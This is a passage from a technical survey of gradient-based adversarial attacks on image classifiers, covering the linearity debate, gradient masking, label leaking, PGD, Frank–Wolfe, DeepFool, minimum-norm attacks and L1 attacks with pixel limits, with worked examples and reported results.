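| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 31.0% | 59.9% | 72.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 39.3% | 41.4% | 49.3% |

On the two Qwen models, ten-step attacks succeeded about three times as often as single-step attacks but took roughly ten times as long. Someone who needs many successful attacks quickly and does not care which prompts they work on may therefore still prefer a single step.

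A comparison can also understate PGD's strength if the steps are too small. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, ten-step PGD overtook FGSM only once the step size reached 0.05. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a coordinate by at most 0.1, only a third of what a limit of 0.3 allows.

### The dispute over linearity as the cause

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their linear step as evidence that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to produce adversarial examples. This claim is separate from whether the formulas are optimal. A linear step could also work well on networks that are fragile for some other reason.

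Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, first object to the argument from dimension. The effect of the sign step on w·x grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, but so does w·x itself if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, which leaves their ratio constant. To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels per side and trained a linear classifier at each size, both with an error rate of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified required a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger, which is about the same change per pixel.

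Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, by contrast, found that networks became easier to attack as images grew. The two results are compatible because the growth of w·x depends on how well the weights match the image. If the weights follow a pattern in the image, the pixels' contributions add up and w·x grows like d. This happens in Tanay and Griffin's classifier, whose weights look like an average 3 minus an average 7. If the weights are unrelated to the image, as in a network before training, the contributions mostly cancel and w·x grows only like √d. For weights of a fixed typical size, the attacker's gain grows like d in both cases, so it outgrows w·x only when the weights are unrelated to the image.

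Tanay and Griffin also construct a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and solid black or white in the right half, depending on the class. A linear classifier learns to give no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes. This shows that a linear model with 10,000 inputs can be robust.

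Their own explanation is that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary lies close to the data, which can happen if it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose two classes lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the second coordinate is almost always zero. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) classify the data equally well, but the L2 distance from each class to the boundary is 1 with the first weights and 1/√101, or about 0.1, with the second. Both classifiers are linear, so linearity cannot explain why only the second is vulnerable to small perturbations.

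*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested how linear real networks are near an image. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm finds every point where a straight line passes from one region to the next. Using it, they found that the lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to their FGSM versions crossed many regions. On one of the two datasets, normally trained networks had a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance in the FGSM direction as in a random direction.

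Crossing many regions would not matter if the gradient were nearly the same in all of them, and Sotoudeh and Thakur accept that the argument does not need strict linearity. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average difference was more than 250%, so the tangent plane described the network poorly over that distance.

That figure combines changes in the gradient's length and direction, which affect an attack differently. If the gradient grew to 3.5 times its original length without changing direction, it would differ from its original value by 250%, but the FGSM direction would still be right. The measurement is therefore strong evidence against using the linear gain to predict the size of the damage, but less clear evidence against the choice of direction.

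Adversarially trained networks crossed up to five times fewer regions for the same change in input. The more robust networks were therefore also more linear, which fits poorly with the original explanation.

The mathematics of the linearised problem still holds, as does the finding that its solution often fools real networks. But the claim that linearity alone makes models vulnerable is not true in general. The worst perturbation of a linear model is easy to find, but the damage it does depends on how large ε‖w‖_dual is compared with the score that the attacker has to overcome.

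### Gradient masking

A one-step attack can also fail because of gradient masking, where the gradient is uninformative even though adversarial examples exist nearby. For example, some networks round their internal values to save memory. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) explains that the derivative of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so the computed gradient vanishes or becomes erratic. An attacker can get around this by computing the perturbation on a similar network without rounding and using it against the rounded one.

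Gradient masking can occur without changing the model's decisions. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 leaves the highest score highest, so every image keeps its label and every adversarial example still works. But if the correct class led by 2, it now leads by 2,000, and rounding makes the gradient of the cross-entropy exactly zero, so FGSM returns the original image. An attacker can restore the gradient by dividing the scores by 1,000, or by attacking the difference between two scores instead of the cross-entropy.

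In other cases the gradient is nonzero but misleading. In the overshooting example, the full sign step did not increase the loss, even though the gradient at the original input was nonzero. Training on FGSM examples can produce networks that behave this way, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

One way to detect gradient masking is to remove the limit on the perturbation. With ε = 1, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in elections, reports that nearly all such attacks on a ResNet-20 failed to achieve this. A multi-step attack with momentum, for example, left 16% accuracy on one dataset. The model could not have been robust to unlimited changes, so the fault lay with the attacks, which used the cross-entropy loss.

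A successful one-step attack is therefore much more informative than a failed one. Running the model on the perturbed image confirms that FGSM changed the label, but a better attack may still succeed where FGSM fails. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest 49 published defences without random components. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, and by more than 30 percentage points in eight. Masking was not necessarily the cause each time, but the results show how often overly weak attacks make defences look good.

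### Label leaking

Another weakness of FGSM is that the perturbation can reveal the correct label when FGSM uses that label to compute it. The clearest example is logistic regression, where the best perturbation is −ε sign(w) for every image of class +1 and +ε sign(w) for every image of class −1. Anyone who knows sign(w) can tell the correct class from the sign of the perturbation, without looking at what the image shows.

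A network that trains on FGSM examples can learn to do the same. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described this effect, called label leaking, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. A typical symptom is higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones, which shouldn't happen if the perturbation only does harm. The apparent robustness disappears when the attacker uses a perturbation that doesn't follow the learned pattern.

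A simple remedy is to compute the gradient with the label the model predicts. The perturbation then depends only on the image and the model, so it adds no information about the correct answer. This step may correct images that the model already misclassifies, so a fair measurement of robust accuracy should count those images as errors even if the step corrects them.

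## Repeating the linear step in multi-step attacks

A single linear step relies on the gradient at the original image, even where the loss stops being approximately linear long before the step ends. Multi-step attacks recompute the gradient at each step and apply the same closed-form solutions to it. This takes one more forward and backward pass per step. Projected gradient descent takes short steps and projects back onto the norm ball whenever it leaves. The Frank–Wolfe method moves part of the way towards the full-budget perturbation that is best for the linearised loss. Minimum-norm attacks linearise the decision boundary instead of the loss and step onto the linearised boundary.

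### Projected gradient descent

Write g(δ) for the input gradient at x + δ, so that g(0) is the gradient g at the original image. Each round of projected gradient descent (PGD) has two parts:

1. Move from δ to u = δ + αs, where α is the step length and s is the linear maximiser for g(δ) with a budget of 1.
2. Replace u by the point of the norm ball closest to it in Euclidean distance, its projection.

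Under an L-infinity limit, s is the sign of the gradient, so each round is a small FGSM step. Balda and colleagues trace the method to the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM, and to a later version that starts from a random point in the ball. Different starting points can lead to different peaks of the loss. Balda and colleagues also point out that linearising around a new point doesn't change the form of the problem. The loss at that point is a constant, so only the gradient in the formula changes.

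In some descriptions of PGD, each step adds a multiple of the raw gradient, but this works badly when the model is confident. For two classes, the length of the cross-entropy gradient is the length of the margin's gradient times the probability of the wrong class. If that probability is one in a million, a raw step is 500,000 times shorter than it would be at the decision boundary for the same margin gradient. The linear maximiser keeps the attack moving because its length is the same for any nonzero gradient, however small.

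The projection depends on the ball:

- L-infinity: clip every coordinate of u to the range from −ε to ε.
- L2: if ‖u‖₂ exceeds ε, multiply u by ε/‖u‖₂.
- L1: if ‖u‖₁ exceeds ε, replace each uᵢ by sign(uᵢ) max(|uᵢ| − τ, 0), with the threshold τ chosen so that the absolute values add up to ε.

The L1 rule, called soft thresholding, reduces the magnitude of every coordinate by the same amount, or sets the coordinate to zero if its magnitude is smaller than that amount. The total reduction needed to reach the L1 limit is the same however it is divided among the coordinates, and the Euclidean distance is smallest when they share it as equally as possible. For u = (0.1, −0.06, 0.02, 0) and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.03 and the projection is (0.07, −0.03, 0, 0), at a distance of 0.047 from u. Rescaling u to fit the ball would give about (0.056, −0.033, 0.011, 0), at a distance of 0.053.

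An attacker can find τ by sorting the coordinates, which takes O(d log d) time. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, consider such operations negligible compared with a pass through the network, which has far more parameters than the image has coordinates.

For images, a final clip returns every pixel to its valid range. The original image is already valid, so this clip cannot increase the change to any pixel, and the perturbation stays within the limit. Projecting onto the ball and then clipping gives the exact projection onto the valid part of the ball under L-infinity, but generally not under L1 or L2.

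### The norm of the step and the norm of the ball

The step and the ball need not use the same norm. An attacker can move along the L2-normalised gradient and then clip to an L-infinity ball, because any direction that raises the loss can serve as a step. However, the step's norm affects how far a given step size α moves each coordinate. An L-infinity step of 0.01 moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by 0.01. An L2 step of 1 moves the coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by a root-mean-square amount of 0.018, and those of an ImageNet image by 0.0026.

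A long gradient step followed by clipping can reproduce the sign step. In the running example, with g = (4, −2, 1, 0) and ε = 0.1, an L2 step of length 0.5 from zero reaches about (0.436, −0.218, 0.109, 0). Clipping turns this into (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0), the FGSM perturbation. A step of length 0.1 would give about (0.087, −0.044, 0.022, 0), which needs no clipping but gains much less under this limit.

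### The Frank–Wolfe method

The Frank–Wolfe method avoids projection. In each round it computes v, the linear maximiser for g(δ) with the full budget ε, and moves a fraction γ of the way towards it:

δ_new = (1 − γ)δ + γv, with γ between 0 and 1.

Since δ and v both have norm at most ε, the triangle inequality gives ‖δ_new‖ ≤ (1 − γ)ε + γε = ε. Every iterate therefore stays in the ball, whichever norm defines it.

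Under an L1 limit, v has one nonzero coordinate, so k rounds starting from a zero perturbation can change at most k coordinates, and fewer if the same coordinate is chosen more than once. For attacks on neural networks, this control over sparsity may matter more than avoiding the projection, which takes little compute compared with the gradient.

Korotkova and Katrutsa give γ = 2/(k + 2) as a standard choice, where k counts the rounds from zero. The first round then jumps all the way to the one-step solution, and later rounds correct it by smaller and smaller fractions. The path can zigzag, because v jumps between corners of the ball while the best perturbation may lie between them. Korotkova and Katrutsa tested several remedies:

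- The momentum version computes v from a running average of past gradients.
- The away-step version keeps a list of the earlier maximisers that make up δ and can reduce the weight of the one that now looks worst.
- The pairwise version moves weight directly from the worst of these to the newest maximiser.

In their L1 attacks, the momentum and away-step versions brought no significant gain over the basic method.

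For a non-convex loss, the known guarantee concerns the Frank–Wolfe gap,

G(δ) = g(δ)·(v − δ) = ε‖g(δ)‖_dual − g(δ)·δ.

This is the largest further gain within the ball under the linear approximation at x + δ. At δ = 0 it equals the largest linear gain, and it is zero if δ is a linear maximiser for g(δ).

A short calculation shows how fast the gap must shrink. As before, let β be the largest curvature of the loss in the ball and r the Euclidean length of the longest perturbation. No two points of the ball are more than 2r apart, so by Taylor's theorem each round changes the loss by at least γG − 2βr²γ². Let R be the most that the loss can rise above its starting value. The rises over T rounds cannot add up to more than R, which gives

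smallest gap ≤ R/(γT) + 2βr²γ.

The best constant fraction is γ = √(R/(2βr²T)), provided T is large enough that this is at most 1. The bound then becomes √(8βr²R/T), so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. Korotkova and Katrutsa cite the same 1/√T rate for the basic and momentum versions.

A small gap means that the attack has nearly reached a point where no direction into the ball raises the loss at first order. Such a point may be a saddle point or a local maximum with a low loss, so a small gap does not guarantee a high loss. The proof also requires a smooth loss, which a ReLU network does not have.

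### Three steps on a curved loss

The curved loss from the previous section shows how the two methods behave. Its rise above the original loss is

4δ₁ − 2δ₂ + δ₃ − 70δ₁²,

so g(δ) = (4 − 140δ₁, −2, 1, 0). Under an L-infinity limit of 0.1, the full FGSM step gains nothing and the best perturbation, about (0.029, −0.1, 0.1, 0), gains 0.357. In the table, PGD uses sign steps of 0.05 and Frank–Wolfe uses the fractions 1, 2/3 and 1/2.

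| Round | PGD perturbation | Rise | Frank–Wolfe perturbation | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, 0) | 0.175 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, −0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.3 | (−0.033, −0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.089 |
| 3 | (0.05, −0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.325 | (0.033, −0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.356 |

After the first PGD round, the first coordinate of the gradient is 4 − 7 = −3, so the second round moves the first coordinate of the perturbation back to zero, while the other two reach the limit. The third round would move those two to −0.15 and 0.15, but the projection clips them to −0.1 and 0.1.

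From here PGD alternates between δ₁ = 0 and δ₁ = 0.05, because each sign step changes δ₁ by 0.05. Halving the fourth step gives δ₁ = 0.025 and a rise of 0.356. APGD adapts its step size during the attack for reasons like this.

Frank–Wolfe starts with the failed FGSM step and crosses back past zero before it gets close to the best perturbation. Its fourth round, with γ = 2/5, moves δ₁ to −0.02 and lowers the rise to 0.192. With either method, an attacker should therefore return the best perturbation found rather than the last one.

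### DeepFool

PGD and Frank–Wolfe need a budget in advance, so an evaluator who wants to measure robustness at several budgets has to run them again for each one. A minimum-norm attack needs only one run, because the evaluator can calculate the model's accuracy at every budget from the sizes of the perturbations the attack finds.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds a multi-step attack from the formula for the distance to a hyperplane. With two classes, the attack linearises the score whose sign decides the label, takes the shortest step to where this linear function is zero, and repeats from there until the label changes. This is Newton's method for solving one equation in many variables.

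With more classes, each rival has its own boundary. At the current point, let mₖ be the original class's lead over class k, and let wₖ be the gradient of class k's score minus the gradient of the original class's score. A round of DeepFool then works as follows:

1. For every rival k, estimate the distance to its boundary as mₖ/‖wₖ‖_q.
2. Choose the rival with the smallest estimate, and write m and w for its lead and gradient.
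3. Add a step with coordinates m sign(wᵢ)|wᵢ|^(q−1)/‖w‖_q^q.

The third line is the general formula for the linear maximiser, scaled so that the rival class's score equals the current class's under the linear approximation. For L-infinity, the formula becomes m sign(w)/‖w‖₁.

The nearest competing class is not always the one with the second-highest score, and it can depend on the norm. Suppose the original class leads class A by 1.2 and class B by 0.84, so B has the higher score of the two, and let w_A = (4, −2, 1, 0) and w_B = (3, 0, 0, 0). B is 0.28 away under every norm, while A is 0.171 away under L-infinity, 0.262 under L2 and 0.3 under L1. DeepFool therefore steps towards A under L-infinity and L2, and towards B under L1.

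The rounds often converge to a point on the boundary, where the label has not yet changed, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross the boundary.

"DeepFool: a simple and accurate method to fool deep neural networks" compares DeepFool with FGSM and the box-constrained L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, using the average ratio of the perturbation's L2 norm to the image's.

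| Network and images | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% | 100% | 25% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 12% | 2.4% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% | 4.7% | not reported |

For the CIFAR-10 network, an adversarial example took 1.1 seconds with DeepFool, 0.18 with FGSM and more than 50 with L-BFGS.

The comparison with FGSM overstates the benefit of repeated linearisation. FGSM used one perturbation size for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so easily fooled images received far larger perturbations than they needed. The test also measured sign steps by their L2 norm. The comparison with L-BFGS is more informative because both attacks fit the perturbation to each image and aim for a small L2 norm.

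DeepFool does not guarantee the smallest perturbation, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge. Each step is the shortest for its own linearisation, but the steps together may reach the boundary at a point that is not the closest to the original image, and the algorithm stops there.

### The fast minimum-norm attack

An attack can keep improving after it first crosses the boundary if it treats the budget as a variable. Pintor, Roli and colleagues, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, combine this idea with PGD. Their attack uses the margin m, the correct class's score minus the highest other score, because it saturates less than the cross-entropy. Each round first updates the budget:

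- Before the attack has found any adversarial example, it sets ε = ‖δ‖_p + m/‖∇m‖_q, with m and its gradient taken at x + δ.
- If the current point is adversarial, it multiplies ε by 1 − γ, and never lets ε exceed the norm of the best example so far.
- If the current point is not adversarial but an earlier one was, it multiplies ε by 1 + γ.

Here γ is a small fraction that shrinks over the run and is unrelated to the Frank–Wolfe fraction. The first rule uses the distance formula at the current point, x + δ. The linearised boundary is m/‖∇m‖_q away from that point, so by the triangle inequality a ball of the new radius around x is large enough to reach it.

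The attack then takes a step that lowers the margin, projects the result onto the new ball and clips the pixels to their valid range. It crosses the boundary back and forth in smaller and smaller steps, and the point can move along the boundary to a place closer to x.

Pintor and colleagues allowed each attack about 1,000 queries to the network per run and tuned its settings separately for every image. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against L-infinity attacks, their attack had a median L1 perturbation of 3.04, compared with 3.75 for the Brendel & Bethge attack and 4.79 for FAB, another attack that works near the boundary. Under L-infinity, the three medians were nearly equal, at 0.032, 0.032 and 0.033. When each attack used the same settings for all images, the L1 gap widened, with medians of 4.28 for their attack and 7.02 for Brendel & Bethge.

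The attack also did at least as well as PGD at fixed budgets, the task PGD is designed for. On an ImageNet ResNet-18, it succeeded on 38.4% of images under L1 and 55.2% under L-infinity, compared with 31.4% and 51.0% for PGD. On a VGG-16 network, the two tied at 49.0% under L-infinity. A given PGD run may therefore not find the strongest perturbation, despite PGD's reputation as the best attack that uses only gradients.

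In this version, the step is the L2-normalised gradient, whatever norm defines the ball. Pintor and colleagues tried initial step lengths of 1, 5 and 10 for the other norms but needed 10, 100 and 1,000 for L-infinity, because an L2 step is spread over many coordinates and changes each one only slightly.

Mura, Floris and colleagues (2025), in *HO-FMN*, replaced this step with the linear maximiser in the ball's own norm, which is the sign of the gradient for L-infinity. They also made the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule interchangeable. They dropped the initial distance estimate, which needs the gradient of the margin, because computing that gradient alongside another loss's would take an extra backward pass. Their version instead starts with no limit on ε. For each model, an automatic search tries 32 settings for each combination of loss, optimiser and schedule.

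Mura and colleagues compared the tuned attack with APGD on 12 robust models under L-infinity limits. It reduced robust accuracy further than the better of two APGD versions on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models and all three ImageNet models. In a timing test, it found minimum-norm perturbations in about 5 seconds, excluding more than four minutes of tuning for each combination, while APGD took about 20 seconds to search over budgets. The new step may have contributed to the improvement, but the experiments also changed several other parts of the attack, so they do not isolate its effect.

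Matyasko and Chau adapt a penalty instead of a budget. They minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's norm and a loss that is low when the model is wrong. The weight on the loss rises while the image keeps its correct label and falls once the label changes. A penalty on the norm alone does not work with a linearised loss, so their update adds the squared distance from the current perturbation to make the solution finite. For L1, the update is a gradient step followed by soft thresholding, where the penalty and step size, rather than a budget, set the threshold.

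### The condition that the best perturbations share

All these attacks look for points that satisfy the fixed-point condition from the section on dual norms: a perturbation δ that maximises the true loss over the ball must also be a linear maximiser for g(δ), the gradient at x + δ. If that gradient is not zero and p lies strictly between 1 and ∞, this means that

δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ(δ)) |gᵢ(δ)|^(q−1) / ‖g(δ)‖_q^(q−1).

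The Frank–Wolfe gap is zero exactly when δ is a linear maximiser for g(δ). Under an L2 limit, a PGD step with a nonzero gradient leaves δ unchanged only if δ points along g(δ) and has length ε, as in the formula for p = 2.

The smallest adversarial perturbation δ, with norm ρ, also satisfies the condition when the negative gradient of the margin replaces g(δ). No perturbation with norm below ρ changes the label, so the margin is never negative in the ball of radius ρ. The margin is zero at δ, so δ minimizes it over the ball. DeepFool can stop at a boundary point that violates this condition, whereas the fast minimum-norm attack keeps moving along the boundary towards a point that satisfies it.

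The formula also suggests an algorithm: insert the current δ on the right, compute a new δ and repeat. This is the Frank–Wolfe method with γ = 1 in every round. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) prove that it converges under an L2 limit if

K = 2εβ/‖g‖₂ is less than 1.

In that case the gradient changes by at most εβ, which is less than half its original length, anywhere in the ball. It therefore never vanishes, and its direction changes slowly enough that each repetition multiplies the distance between any two perturbations by at most K/(2 − K), which is 1/3 for K = 0.5. The repetitions therefore converge to a single solution from any starting point in the ball.

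Mehouachi and Jabari derive the fixed-point formula for a loss that is convex in the ball, but K < 1 is enough without convexity. The gradient is never zero, so the maximum must lie on the surface and satisfy the formula. Only one point satisfies it, so the repetitions converge to the true maximum.

The curved loss has β = 140 and ‖g‖₂ = 4.583. For an L2 budget of 0.01, K is 0.61, and the first coordinate settles quickly, taking the values 0.0087, 0.0078 and 0.0079. For a budget of 0.1, K is 6.1, and the first coordinate ends up jumping between about 0.099 and −0.098, although the best value is 0.025. Frank–Wolfe with smaller fractions and PGD with short steps reduce these jumps. Ordinary networks at common budgets probably have K well above 1, since Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradient changed by more than 250% on average on the way to an FGSM image.

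The guarantee is weaker for p above 2. The power |gᵢ|^(q−1) is infinitely steep at zero, so a tiny change in a gradient coordinate near zero can change δᵢ a lot. Mehouachi and Jabari therefore assume that every coordinate of the gradient stays a fixed distance from zero, and their code adds a small constant to the absolute values. Even with this assumption, their bound only compares the map's output at δ with its output at zero, which does not prove that the repetitions converge. They leave p below 2 to future work.

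Under an L-infinity limit, the best perturbation still solves the linear problem for the gradient at that perturbation, but the sign formula may not produce it. In the curved example, the best δ₁ is 1/35 ≈ 0.029, where the gradient's first coordinate is 4 − 140/35 = 0. Every δ₁ from −0.1 to 0.1 then solves the linear problem equally well, and the sign formula gives 0 instead of 1/35.

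## L1 attacks on images: pixel limits and less sparse steps

Under an L1 limit, the best perturbation for the linearised loss puts the whole budget into one coordinate, but an image's colour values must stay between 0 and 1. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12, the one-coordinate solution uses at most 1 of the 12 units after clipping to this range, and 0.5 on average if the colour values are spread evenly across it. The exact solution for images uses the rest of the budget on other coordinates.

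### Filling the coordinates in order

Only a move in the direction of the gradient's sign raises the linearised loss. Write zᵢ for the room that coordinate i has in that direction, which is 1 − xᵢ if gᵢ is positive and xᵢ if gᵢ is negative. If the attacker moves each coordinate by aᵢ in its helpful direction, the problem becomes

maximise |g₁|a₁ + … + |g_d|a_d, where 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ zᵢ and a₁ + … + a_d ≤ ε.

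Each unit of budget used on coordinate i adds |gᵢ| to the gain until the coordinate reaches its limit. If |gᵢ| is larger than |gⱼ| and coordinate i is still below its limit, moving budget from j to i raises the gain. The attacker should therefore sort the coordinates by |gᵢ|, from largest to smallest, and push each one to its limit in that order, giving the last coordinate whatever budget is left.

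Croce and Hein prove that this is the exact maximiser. (The proposition they print has the ordering reversed, which would fill the coordinates with the smallest gradients first. Their proof has it the right way round.)

Take the running gradient g = (4, −2, 1, 0), an image x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5) and a budget of 0.5. The first coordinate can rise by only 0.1. The second can fall by 0.2, and the third gets the remaining 0.2. The best perturbation is

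δ = (0.1, −0.2, 0.2, 0), with a gain of 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0.

Clipping the one-coordinate solution (0.5, 0, 0, 0) gives (0.1, 0, 0, 0), which gains only 0.4. The reversed ordering would put the whole budget into the third coordinate and gain 0.5.

A bound similar to Hölder's inequality confirms that no allowed perturbation does better. For any number t ≥ 0,

|gᵢ|aᵢ = taᵢ + (|gᵢ| − t)aᵢ ≤ taᵢ + max(|gᵢ| − t, 0)zᵢ.

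Adding this up over the coordinates shows that the gain is at most

tε + Σ max(|gᵢ| − t, 0)zᵢ.

The filling rule reaches this bound when t is the gradient magnitude of the last coordinate to receive any budget. In the example, t = 1 and the bound is 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.0. If the coordinate with the largest gradient magnitude has room for the whole budget, t equals ‖g‖_∞ and the bound is the usual ε‖g‖_∞.

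Croce and Hein also calculate how many coordinates the exact solution changes when the colour values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The room in each coordinate is then also uniform, whatever the gradient's sign, so the count is the number of random draws between 0 and 1 needed for their sum to reach ε. On average this is slightly more than 2ε. For ε = 12 it is about 24.7, or 0.8% of the coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image. The count can differ for real images, such as those in MNIST, where most pixels are pure black or white. The room in those pixels is either 0 or 1, so the count is closer to ε.

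The pixel limits also change the earlier comparison of the three norms. For a Gaussian gradient with 3,072 coordinates, the one-coordinate formula gave a gain of 44 at ε = 12. With uniform colour values, clipping that solution leaves a gain of about 1.9. Filling the coordinates in order of gradient size gains roughly 35, which is still more than the L2 attacker's 28. For a gradient with a single nonzero coordinate, the gain falls from 665 to at most 55, because no other coordinate can contribute.

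### Pixel limits under the other norms

Under an L-infinity limit, clipping the step to the pixel range gives the exact optimum. Each coordinate has its own interval, so the best choice is to move it by ε or by zᵢ, whichever is smaller. Clipping one coordinate doesn't allow the others to move further.

For p strictly between 1 and ∞, clipping does free budget, and the attacker has to redistribute it. The problem is to maximise Σ|gᵢ|aᵢ subject to Σaᵢ^p ≤ ε^p and 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ zᵢ. Charge a price μ for each unit of Σaᵢ^p. The attacker can then choose each aᵢ separately to maximise

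|gᵢ|aᵢ − μaᵢ^p.

The slope of this expression, |gᵢ| − pμaᵢ^(p−1), falls as aᵢ grows. It reaches zero at aᵢ = (|gᵢ|/(pμ))^(1/(p−1)), so the best choice is this value or zᵢ, whichever is smaller:

δᵢ = sign(gᵢ) min{zᵢ, (|gᵢ|/(pμ))^(1/(p−1))}.

The penalty must be set so that the p-th powers of the coordinate changes add up to ε^p. No other allowed perturbation can then have a larger gain, because its penalty would be no larger, and the chosen perturbation already maximizes gain minus penalty. If every coordinate can reach its limit without the sum exceeding ε^p, no penalty is needed. Without pixel limits, the result is the general formula, because 1/(p − 1) = q − 1.

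In the example with ε = 0.5, the ordinary L2 solution is about (0.436, −0.218, 0.109, 0). Clipping it gives (0.1, −0.2, 0.109, 0), with a gain of 0.909. The exact solution uses the freed budget to increase the third coordinate, giving (0.1, −0.2, 0.447, 0) and a gain of 1.247. The difference is much smaller at the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for a whole CIFAR-10 image, where a typical colour value moves by only about two of its 255 steps and rarely reaches a limit.

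Duhme and colleagues print a version of the formula that appears to lack the exponent 1/(p − 1), so it is correct only for p = 2. At p = 1.5, for example, a coordinate with half the gradient of another should change by a quarter as much, but the printed formula would change it by half as much. Without clipping, the printed formula's perturbation would point along the gradient for every p. The sparsity of their perturbations changed a lot with p, so their code probably includes the exponent.

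Duhme and colleagues took this step from *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), which uses it in a Frank–Wolfe method for any p above 1. Its aim is to explain a classifier by finding a small change to an image that makes the classifier confident in another class, which is mathematically a targeted attack. Earlier Frank–Wolfe attacks used the maximiser for the norm ball alone and clipped the result.

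### SLIDE and random sparsity

Even the exact L1 solution changes few coordinates. A multi-step attack usually computes only 10 to 100 gradients, so it progresses slowly if each step changes only one coordinate, or even 25. Practical L1 attacks therefore change more coordinates per step, although this makes each step's linear gain smaller.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, introduced the sparse L1 descent attack (SLIDE) for this purpose. Each step works as follows:

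1. Compute the gradient at the current point.
2. Ignore any coordinate that is already at 0 or 1 and would have to leave the valid range.
3. Keep a fixed share of the coordinates, those with the largest gradient magnitudes.
4. Move each of these by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign.
5. Project the perturbation back onto the L1 ball.

With the default share of 1%, SLIDE changes about 31 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image per step. The linear gain per unit of budget is then the average of the 31 largest gradient magnitudes instead of the largest one. For a Gaussian gradient and no pixel limits, this reduces the gain by just over a fifth.

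Tramèr and Boneh compared SLIDE with PGD using one-coordinate steps on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, for up to 1,000 steps. When SLIDE changed a suitable share of coordinates per step, it reached a far higher loss than PGD. It also matched EAD, a slower attack that penalises both the L1 and L2 norms. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against L1 attacks, SLIDE and EAD each reduced accuracy to 66.6%.

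Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, instead drew the number of coordinates for each step at random from 5 to 20 and divided the step equally among them. They also skipped coordinates already at their limits, because the attack can otherwise get stuck pushing the same pixel against its limit. In their experience, the randomness reduced gradient masking in models trained on these attacks.

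It did not remove the problem. A CIFAR-10 model they trained only on this L1 attack kept 69.1% accuracy against it at ε = 12, but 7.9% against their full set of L1 attacks. Most of the drop came from the pointwise attack, which uses no gradients and alone reduced accuracy to 8.4%.

### Exact projection and L1-APGD

SLIDE and the attack of Maini and colleagues project onto the L1 ball and then clip to the valid pixel range. The clipping wastes budget, just as it does for the one-coordinate solution.

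Suppose a step takes the perturbation in the example to (0.5, −0.2, 0.2, 0), with ε = 0.5. Projecting onto the L1 ball reduces each of the three nonzero magnitudes by 0.133 and gives (0.367, −0.067, 0.067, 0). Clipping then cuts the first coordinate to 0.1, so the perturbation uses only 0.233 of the 0.5 budget and has a linear gain of 0.6.

The exact projection applies the pixel limits and the budget together. It reduces every magnitude by a common threshold and caps it at the available room, with the threshold set so that the total is ε. In the example, capping the first coordinate at 0.1 already brings the total down to 0.5, so the threshold is zero and the projection is (0.1, −0.2, 0.2, 0), with a gain of 1.0. Sorting finds the threshold in O(d log d) time, as it does for the L1 ball alone.

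Croce and Hein prove that the clipped version never has a larger L1 norm than the exact projection. In their simulations, it fell well inside the L1 ball when a step changed fewer than 50 coordinates (SLIDE changes 31 by default). Using the exact projection instead improved almost every attack, including SLIDE, on the two models they plotted.

Their own attack, L1-APGD, combines the exact projection with steps that move a varying number of coordinates. At first, each step moves 20% of the coordinates, about 614 for a CIFAR-10 image. After every 4% of the planned steps, the attack counts the coordinates changed by the best perturbation so far, and moves two thirds of that number in each of the next steps. The search thus narrows from many pixels to refining a few. By the end, the number of coordinates moved per step averaged on the order of 2ε, close to the count for the exact linear solution.

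The attack adapts its step size at the same time, starting at ε. While the number of coordinates keeps falling, the attack resets the step size to ε and restarts from the best point. Once the number settles, the attack divides the step size by 1.5 at each check, down to a minimum of ε/10.

Another version runs the first 30% of its steps in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in a ball of radius 2ε, and the rest in the intended ball. The strongest perturbations probably lie on low-dimensional faces of the allowed set. These faces are hard to find directly, but they lie inside the larger balls.

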